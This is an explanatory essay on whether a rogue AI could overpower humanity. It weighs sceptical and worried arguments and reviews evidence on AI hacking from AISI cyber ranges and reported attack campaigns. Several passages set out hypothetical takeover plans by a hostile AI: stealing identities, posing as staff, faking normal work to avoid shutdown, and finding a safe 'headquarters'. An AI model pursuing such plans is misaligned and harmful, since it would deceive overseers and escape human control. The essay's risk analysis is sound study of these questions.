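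The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary security would not stop a hostile superintelligence, so the sensible policy is to avoid making it hostile. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password will probably stop everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would be like Mossad, but it accepts that security controls are valuable while AI remains close to human ability.

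Mossad, however, has a state's budget and field agents, and an AI would need to acquire the equivalent for the comparison to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that thinking alone won't provide these things. But their remedy works only if people restrict what AI systems can access and the restrictions hold when a system tries to get around them. The objection shows that an AI needs access, but not how hard that access would be to get.

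Commenting on *The bullseye framework*, titotal's case against AI doom, Seth Herd objected that titotal had argued against many takeover scenarios without presenting one in which humanity survives in the long term. This objection matters more if each scenario has its own flaw, because somebody may yet think of one that works. If they all fail because they need experiments that people would notice, it matters less, since titotal's criticism also applies to scenarios nobody has written.

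### Forecasts about the limits of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. Computers win at chess because they calculate fast, but most work doesn't reward that kind of speed. In other tasks, much of the outcome depends on chance, and trained people are already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The condition that people act against their own interests matters because in some earlier tests of persuasion, participants only had to say what they believed, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

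The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should lie at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and others then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Anyone who had declared an upper limit at one of these stages would have been wrong.

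Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter that they never meant a fixed limit. Human forecasts improve with better polls, better training and AI tools, so progress in AI can improve both human and AI forecasts. That makes the prediction harder to refute but also less reassuring, because a rogue AI would not share its tools with its opponents, who would need comparable AI of their own.

Some of their judgments were soon out of date. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2025 they said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. People still direct the research at the leading companies, but AI does a growing share of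 it, which makes "nowhere close" difficult to defend.

Their argument about power was never meant to depend on such judgments, because it places many of the limits on AI outside the system, in institutions, regulation and the physical world. A system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. When the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told new sympathisers that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough was a reason to change their minds. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

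*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the inference from "AI's effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is a normal technology", because the effects might be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of the label, but even an AI unlike any earlier technology would still need access to a laboratory, or to somebody willing to work in one, before it could make a new virus.

### Premises that nobody checks

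The third objection is about the quality of the argument. Bareis and colleagues tested it on the 81 academic papers from their September 2024 search, which they expected to meet a higher standard than blogs and books. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defines AI and connects it with existential risk, how it treats timing and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions it discusses.

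They found almost nothing on the last question. Most papers presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing, and said little about the chips, server farms, investment and political decisions behind that growth. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception. He argued that progress will eventually run into resource limits because smaller transistors are becoming harder to make and research is becoming less productive.

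Authors who portrayed AI as humanity's rival often treated wins in games or high test scores as signs of general ability. Those who expected machines to become conscious tended not to explain how better algorithms would produce consciousness. Authors also commonly gave probabilities, and one put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation seem precise.

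The review shows a gap in the papers' arguments but doesn't show that their conclusions are false. An AI might obtain chips and electricity even if no philosopher has explained how. The finding about consciousness matters even less to the four assumptions about ability, since a program doesn't have to be conscious to break into a computer.

The sample also represents the wider debate poorly. The search was too early to include anything from 2025 or 2026, and it left out the books and forum posts in which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others made most of the case for fearing rogue AI. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases they searched, Scopus and Web of Science, don't contain every view. But the only missing views they mention are those of critics, who seem to publish elsewhere, as do many of the people they criticise.

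Still, insiders have made similar complaints about the rest of the literature. Ricón quotes Garfinkel, the first author of the parody about giant machines, who observed in 2019 that the writing on catastrophic AI accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Garfinkel added that it relied on fuzzy concepts and toy examples, and that hardly any sceptical expert had answered it point by point. Ricón suspects that Vingean uncertainty is partly to blame, because people who assume an AGI will always find a way have little reason to work out what that way might be. The later of the two essays titled *The Power of Intelligence* likewise observes that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited.

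Critics have brought the same charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how machines will become intelligent and only insist that they will. Defenders answer that the book is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and that it would be odd for a warning to include instructions. This doesn't answer a second complaint, that the book generalizes too readily from chess and protein structures, where the goal is clear and the data plentiful, to science and strategy, where often neither is true. Yudkowsky and Soares have examined that step at length in the supplement and in earlier essays, but mainly through analogies and thought experiments.

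The two sides also disagree about what to do while a premise remains untested. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 appeared to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies with the example of Covid-19. In early March 2020, some people still thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about, because the forecast assumed that the virus would spread as easily in other countries as it had in China. By the time anyone could confirm this, it was too late to prepare.

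## The case that weaker versions are dangerous enough

Some writers accept most of the limits that sceptics place on intelligence and still think a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe. They set aside the powers that sound like magic and ask what a hostile system could do with the rest.

### Speed, memory and planning

In *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón limits the three powers that takeover stories most often depend on. Ricón assumes that nanotechnology can do nothing that living cells don't already do, that the system can improve itself only a little, and that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. Ricón also assumes that no undiscovered science would help it much, so any weapon it designed would look familiar to an engineer today.

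The weaker system still thinks about a hundred times as fast as a person, starts with all public data, forgets nothing and can devise plans too complicated for people to work out in time. Ricón compares it to a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. Such a company would lose very little of the effort that real companies lose to meetings, staff turnover and office politics. Ricón thinks the system could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

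In one of the essay's scenarios, the AI steals a stranger's identity to set up a company and a bank account online, then hires an assistant to represent it in person. It poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It also poses as several employees on the company's chat system, so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots work, the factory can run itself. In another scenario, the AI breaks into a department store's records and recognises a name that an ordinary hacker might have missed, that of someone in the chain of command for American nuclear weapons.

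These stories need only the weak versions of hacking and persuasion, but they have other problems. Ricón is unsure whether anyone, human or machine, could build good robots without trial and error. The AI would also be too large to run outside a big data centre, so its plan would depend on nobody noticing until the factory could defend itself. And it would at first need people to supply power and spare parts, so it could not begin by releasing a deadly virus.

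The essay gives the system a harmful goal and assumes that every safeguard has failed, so it doesn't show how likely the whole story is. An AI with a more ordinary goal might have no use for such a plan. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that ruling the universe would help with almost any goal, including her own wish for a good romance, but is far too difficult and expensive to be worth attempting. A takeover would be easier for an AI than for Grace, but nobody knows whether it would be easy enough to be the best way to pursue an ordinary goal.

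### Large numbers of ordinary minds

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, does not assume superhuman ability. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more, and argues that the danger comes from the number of copies.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google and at least 5 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on less computing power.

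Ricón objects that this calculation leaves out memory. By his account, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,024 chips with at most 32 gigabytes of memory each. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so those chips could hold only about 90 copies at once. Even if better techniques multiplied that number by a hundred, it would be far below 300 million. But one copy can do the work of many workers, because it can handle many tasks at once, as it does when a chatbot serves many users. Karnofsky's argument could also hold even if his figure were much too high, because a hundredth of it would still exceed the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

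A bigger uncertainty is what the copies would be doing. Grace notes that only the work AI systems put into gaining power for themselves counts towards a takeover, and most might be doing the jobs their owners gave them. Karnofsky sets this question aside by supposing that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky also answers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He says the AIs would look for a "headquarters", property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or exploit flaws in their own company's computers to appear to be doing their normal work. He argues that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because that would leave the world full of computers on which an escaped AI could run copies of itself. He describes this situation with a phrase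 from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### Disasters short of a takeover

Ricón and Karnofsky ask how little ability an AI would need to defeat humanity. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) also considers smaller disasters. Bostrom's scenario ends when an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people.

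An AI might reach that level with a single "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, while remaining mediocre at everything else. This answers the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity, because the AI needs to excel at only one dangerous thing. How good it must be depends on the defences it faces. In some positions it would need no special talent, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal can start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

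An AI could also gain power without escaping or breaking into anything. Its owners might release it because they want to make money, because they trust it, or because they are close to death and desperate. Or it might officially remain an adviser but make the decisions in practice. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, managers might follow it because they feared losing their jobs if they ignored it.

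### How the assumptions combine

Several doubtful assumptions can add up to a small danger or a large one, depending on how they combine. The percentages in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Structure | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All five assumptions must hold; each has an independent 50% chance | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Any one of three routes is enough; each has an independent 30% chance | 1 − 0.7³ | 66% |
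| Any one of three routes is enough, but all depend on AI becoming very capable | 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) | 47% |
| As in the previous row, but the AI also needs a motive, which has a 50% chance | 0.5 × 0.47 | 23% |

Neither row fits the five assumptions well. The first is how a sceptic might add them up, and the second is how a worried person might. An AI will not turn against people without some motive, however able it is, so every story about rogue AI requires the fifth assumption. The abilities, by contrast, can partly replace one another. An AI that can't steal money might earn it, and one that can't hack into a laboratory might persuade someone who works there. This has limits, because hacking doesn't produce a working robot, and an AI whose plan takes months must avoid being shut down for that long.

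The same reasoning applies to the sources of an AI's abilities. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that either speed or mathematical ability alone could be enough for an AI to quickly outperform people in science and engineering. This kind of argument is disjunctive, meaning that only one of its branches has to be true, whereas a conjunctive argument needs all its parts to be true.

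The abilities also have a common cause, since a more capable AI would probably be better at all of them. In the third row, AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming very capable. If it does, each route has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it doesn't, none of them works. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 66 to 47 per cent, because the failures tend to happen together. The successes do too, so the chance that all three work rises from about 3 to 11 per cent. A common cause therefore weakens the argument that one of many routes is bound to succeed, but makes stories that need several abilities at once more believable.

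### Too many steps, too many routes

In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against calculations like the one in the first row. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on six stages that Trump had a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left, the same method would have given him a 25 per cent chance, but his chances on prediction markets were 74 per cent.

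Yudkowsky finds three common mistakes in such calculations. People estimate the probability of each stage without considering what it would imply if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook possible ways around a stage. And they prefer middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The first mistake matters most here. If an AI had already broken into a well-defended network, it would probably be good at planning and deception too, so 50 per cent might be much too low for the next assumption.

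Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply the probabilities of successive steps goes too far, because the method is correct when each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies, and Kaufman replied that he had done this. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

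*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance, for a total of 20 per cent. Someone who guesses 5 per cent for each will get a total of 50 per cent. In practice people rarely write out the sum. They just say the case is disjunctive, and the exaggeration goes unnoticed.

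A route can also have unstated steps. The robot company in Ricón's scenario has to pass identity checks, hire staff who don't ask too many questions, build robots that work, and grow without attracting inspectors. If a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance of happening. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, the whole story has an 8 per cent chance. Readers are bad at noticing this because detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely. Yudkowsky, in *Burdensome Details*, cites an experiment in which 68 per cent of participants thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and make a particular spending cut than to support unwed mothers at all.

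An argument that AI will ruin humanity can omit its most important step. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. He accepts that these things are connected, which makes survival likelier than the product of their separate chances, but he thinks humanity's general incompetence connects them, citing the American government's response to Covid-19. In a comment, titotal pointed out that the list leaves out one of its premises, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is poor, noting that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. His answer returns to the argument from vastly superior intelligence,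 which Ricón and Karnofsky had tried to avoid.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, asks sceptics to explain how humanity would survive and describes four possibilities. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it that powerful. Under alignment, powerful systems exist but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. Under oversight, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

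Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk is about 6 per cent. For an optimist who puts each chance at 90 per cent, the risk is 0.01 per cent, and for a pessimist who puts each at 10 per cent, it is 66 per cent. A ninefold difference in the chance that each safeguard fails becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the overall risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk over the next few thousand years is at least 5 per cent.

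The four stories show where the case for weaker versions can fail, and the weaker powers affect each story differently. A technical plateau becomes less reassuring because progress would have to stop early. Millions of AIs no cleverer than people might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Alignment still removes the motive for harm, whatever the AI's abilities. The AI wouldn't need perfect morals and could even be indifferent to humanity, provided that it didn't compete with people for resources or resist their control.

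Oversight looks more likely to work against an AI with limited powers, since such an AI is easier to catch. Cappelen and colleagues still doubt that it would work indefinitely, because every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a supervisor or an off switch. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years, but only 1 per cent over ten years, and it would accumulate more slowly if safety improved.

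A weaker AI is also more likely to try something and fail in public, which could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which held back the American nuclear industry although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. An AI accident might not lead to a ban if people blamed the AI's operators or thought a small fix would prevent another accident.

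### Defenders and rivals

The main reply to Ricón and Karnofsky is that people would also have AI to help them. Grace argues that a rogue AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an image generator. If defenders' tools keep pace, a rogue AI's advantage may stay small even as its abilities grow.

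Ricón agrees that the outcome of a conflict isn't fixed and wants society to prepare for one, with better computer security and specialised AIs to guard against hostile ones. Ivan Vendrov, who read a draft of the essay, compared this to building taller barriers along the motorway because self-driving cars are unsafe. Ricón conceded that making one system safe usually costs less than adapting everything around it, but answered that it doesn't help against someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose.

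Defensive AIs are useful only if they stay on the defenders' side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between many AIs would not protect people if the AIs shared goals that conflicted with ours and cooperated. He assumes, without argument, that they would cooperate. Copies of one model might well do so, but systems trained by competing companies for different purposes would have less reason to. Cappelen and colleagues count a lasting stalemate between hostile AIs as another way humanity could survive, although they doubt it would hold for thousands of years.

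Rivalry could also make AIs act sooner. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems have only a slim chance of success, but each expects its chances to get worse if it waits, because a stronger rival may move first. They attack early, and people contain them only after catastrophic damage. Competition would then have prevented a takeover but caused a smaller disaster.

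Defenders would also have to keep winning, because every powerful AI after the first must either be safe itself or be one that existing AIs can stop, as a participant in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* observed. Whether they can stop it depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Policies that help with one danger can make another worse, according to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting access to the most powerful models keeps them away from reckless users but concentrates power in a few hands. Distributing them widely would equip more defenders but also create more places where an AI could go wrong.

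## Can an AI break into any networked computer?

Hacking is the easiest of the four abilities to test. Researchers can build a network, tell a model to break into it and see how far it gets. Criminals and spies have also used AI agents against real companies and governments, and AI developers have described some of the campaigns they caught.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Most intrusions go through the same stages. The intruder first gains control of one machine or one person's account. They then look for credentials, the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to identify themselves, and use them to move from machine to machine. The usual aim is an administrator's account that controls the whole network, because whoever holds it can read, copy or change almost anything there.

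An intruder can get stuck at any stage. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, described an exercise in which its own team attacked an organisation to test its defences. The team entered through a web server with a known, unrepaired flaw and took full control of that part of the network. It could go no further because it had no credentials for the other part, which ran on Windows. In a parallel effort, the team got into the Windows part through phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages. There it found unsecured administrator credentials, took control of everything, and crossed into a partner organisation's network.

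A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Intruders often break in without one. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* covers a later set of CISA exercises in which the weak points were settings, credentials and permissions that the organisations could have checked themselves. After a hunt for intruders, CISA (2025) advised organisations not to store passwords in plain text on workstations or share one administrator password among many machines.

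Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a large organisation. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being set up correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 37 per cent. An intruder needs only one incorrectly set up machine to begin.

Defenders can make up for some of this by monitoring their networks. At one organisation in the later exercises, security staff took no more than 20 minutes to cut off each of the three machines that CISA's team had taken over, which forced the team to abandon its route. When the exercise resumed from a position inside the network, the team found other ways to reach important systems. A test in which nobody responds therefore overstates how well an attacker would do against an alert security team.

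### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attack or defence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

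*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Letting a model run ten times as long improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the user.

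Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. It failed to solve Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't show what it could do to the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next month a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

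These networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, no one was actively defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but that these tests could not show how it would do against a well-defended one.

### Small gains in reliability

Going from three successes to six may take only a small gain in skill. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard, each succeeds or fails independently, and a single failure ends the attack. If the chance of getting through one step is *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*³². Raising the chance of finishing from 0.3 to 0.6 then requires *p* to rise only from about 0.963 to about 0.984.

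| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 96.3% | 30% | 2% |
| 98.4% | 60% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 85% | 61% |

Someone who looked only at single steps would hardly notice the difference between a success rate of 96.3 per cent and one of 98.4 per cent, but the higher rate doubles the chance of completing the whole attack. The effect is greater for longer attacks. This is one reason why a model can seem harmless for a long time and then quickly become able to carry out a whole intrusion.

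The real steps are not equally hard. Under these assumptions, a model that finishes 30 per cent of its attempts would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, so its failures came later than the calculation predicts. The later steps also take people longer. AISI's paper estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours, rather than 20. The best run in the paper completed 22 steps, which accounted for only about 6 of those hours, leaving about 8 for the last ten steps.

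Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least this large a lead almost one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

AISI also measures progress with shorter, separate tasks that each test a single skill. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time,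 so the tasks could no longer measure its limit. Experts had timed only some of the tasks, and AISI warns against treating the trend as a law or a forecast.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many recommended security practices, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

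*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

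Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would never fail. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. But even 78 per cent would be far higher than any success rate AISI had measured on its easier ranges seven months earlier.

The conditions of the test matter more than the sample size. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful hacking, no defenders responded to the attacks, and a misconfiguration gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network.

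Safeguards matter most when a person asks a model for help with an attack. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers would therefore find it harder to repeat what AISI did. A rogue AI would be acting on its own initiative, so safeguards that make it refuse other people's requests might not restrain it. A separate monitoring system could still detect the attack.

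The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a good security team can quickly cut off a compromised machine. The more the models relied on the accidental foothold, the less the test shows about whether they can break into a network. But the foothold doesn't make the test unrealistic, because AISI and SpecterOps are specialists who were trying to build a secure network and still left a mistake in it.

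The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, had reviewed the design of Zero Energy and responded on the day of the results. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the centre wanted organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Earlier that year, AISI had directed organisations to the centre's scheme for basic protection and stressed familiar measures that would also help against human intruders, such as installing updates promptly, limiting who has access to what and keeping good logs.

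### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals and governments are already using AI to attack networks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no such attacks with its more capable Mythos model.

In one campaign, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The spies stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

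Other attackers appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the intruders went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

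Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

A single French-speaking activist ran the smallest operation, which targeted 42 European political parties, media organizations and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys to AI services, so other people paid for the computing. A rogue AI that needs computing power could also try using stolen keys, though using somebody else's account is much easier than copying a model's weights to a new machine.

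These cases support the weak version of the hacking assumption almost exactly as stated, since the attackers obtained information, computing power and the means to demand money. Most of the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and devices that nobody had updated. AI made the attacks cheaper and faster, and let one person handle dozens of victims at once.

People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to profit from it. They may have wanted to make these decisions themselves, so the campaigns don't show that an agent couldn't. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, since a person directed every step in several of the worst cases.

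Anthropic selected its most notable cases and could see only what people did with its own models, so the cases can't be used to calculate a general success rate. But the report does include failures. In one, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole keys from one company but never reached the model, despite trying more than a dozen approaches.

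### Defended networks and unknown flaws

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models against a network with defences closer to a real company's. It published the results in August 2026, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the test. Each model had its own machine and issued one command at a time, without any of the supporting software that hackers normally give an agent. Booz Allen scored only the actions that the network's logs proved, and ignored the models' own reports of success.

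Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. When given an employee's stolen credential, Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt. Three other models also gained full control when they started with a credential. Mythos was the only model to take control from outside the network without one.

Claude Sonnet 5 had come fifteenth with a score of 13. Booz Allen then gave the model a program that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task, and with that help it rivalled Mythos. Testing a model by itself can therefore greatly underestimate what it can do with the help of ordinary software. An agent that can write its own tools, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, might not need anyone to supply that software.

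The models did worst at finding real flaws that nobody had planted. Nearly all of them found a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real one in a large, widely used software library. One of them examined the right component and labeled it safe. Booz Allen's report also says that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with the score of zero. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, because it published the results alongside a product for stopping AI attacks.

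GPT-6 Astra, which Booz Allen did not test, has since done better on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that in tests on actual software and hardware the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, roughly two to four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results are among the most direct evidence on the strong version, because Astra is one of the two models that solved Zero Energy every time.

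A model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, is very dangerous but may still be far from able to break into every networked computer. To qualify, it must be able to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI said that its results supported the rating.

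### How quickly these abilities spread

Most of the models in these tests belong to companies that can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Companies cannot do this with downloaded copies of open-weight models, whose weights are available to anyone. Users can also remove the safeguards from these copies.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and got as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

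GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the same lag applied to it, open-weight models with similar hacking ability would appear between about March and June 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because AISI compared the open-weight models with closed ones from before the large jump in April 2026, and it cautions that future open-weight models may not match that jump so quickly. AISI also considers its evidence on long attacks weaker than its evidence on short tasks.

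The price of an attempt also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts doesn't need a high success rate. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.5 and an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2. It cost little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, but that model didn't get as far.

As these models spread, more people will run them carelessly, and there will be more capable systems that nobody supervises. But defenders will have the same models, and owners whom human criminals have already attacked may have repaired some of the weaknesses a rogue AI would have used.

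### What cleverness cannot open

The strong version of the assumption covers every computer with a network connection, but not offline machines. People keep some industrial and military systems offline to protect them from hacking, but these systems still need repairs and updates, which somebody has to bring in. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably because somebody carried it inside. To attack an offline machine, an AI would therefore first have to get access to it or persuade somebody to help. Disconnecting a machine also makes it less useful, so few companies could do it with most of their computers.

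Encryption sets a different limit. A common type of key consists of 128 random binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Because the key is random, intelligence helps only if the encryption method has a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has proved that the methods in common use have no shortcuts, but cryptographers trust them because many people have tried to break them and failed.

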